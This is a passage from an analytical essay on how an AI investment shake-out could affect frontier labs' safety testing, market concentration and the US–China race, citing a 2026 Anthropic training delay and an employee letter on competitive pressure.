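The evidence from 2026 is thin. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its record listing, which fits the idea that well-funded labs can better afford caution. Investors did not punish the delay, and the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, as Parekh relayed from Reuters. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had dipped below their listing price only a week earlier. Public evidence is lacking that any lab cut testing in 2026 because it ran short of money, though a lab would have little reason to publicise this.

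In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Funding was abundant at the time, so that pressure comes at least partly from rivalry. If funding suddenly stopped, companies would also be under pressure to raise cash, and the rivalry might continue.

### Fewer companies at the frontier

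A shake-out would probably leave fewer companies controlling advanced AI, especially if it happened suddenly, because only those with large profits or fresh capital could then buy the failed firms' chips, sites and teams. Steady closures would give smaller labs and new companies a better chance of bidding for them. Evergreening might keep more labs in the market, but a lab that survives on a hyperscaler's money and chips is not fully independent.

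Concentration could then reinforce itself. Gundlach and colleagues argue that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with more computing power, because the best methods help most at large scale. But *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) raises the possibility that if revenue from larger models stops growing fast enough, the leaders' advantage in computing power will stop widening. Smaller developers might then catch up, particularly if they could rent cheap chips after a crash.

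Having fewer labs would have mixed effects on safety. Three companies could agree on testing rules more easily than ten, and a government could inspect them more thoroughly. But researchers who objected to a lab's decisions would have fewer other places to work, and a flaw in one company's model would affect more customers.

An American crash would not necessarily slow developers elsewhere. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long run. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If funding dried up only in the United States, safety researchers there could lose much of the time they had gained as Chinese labs caught up.
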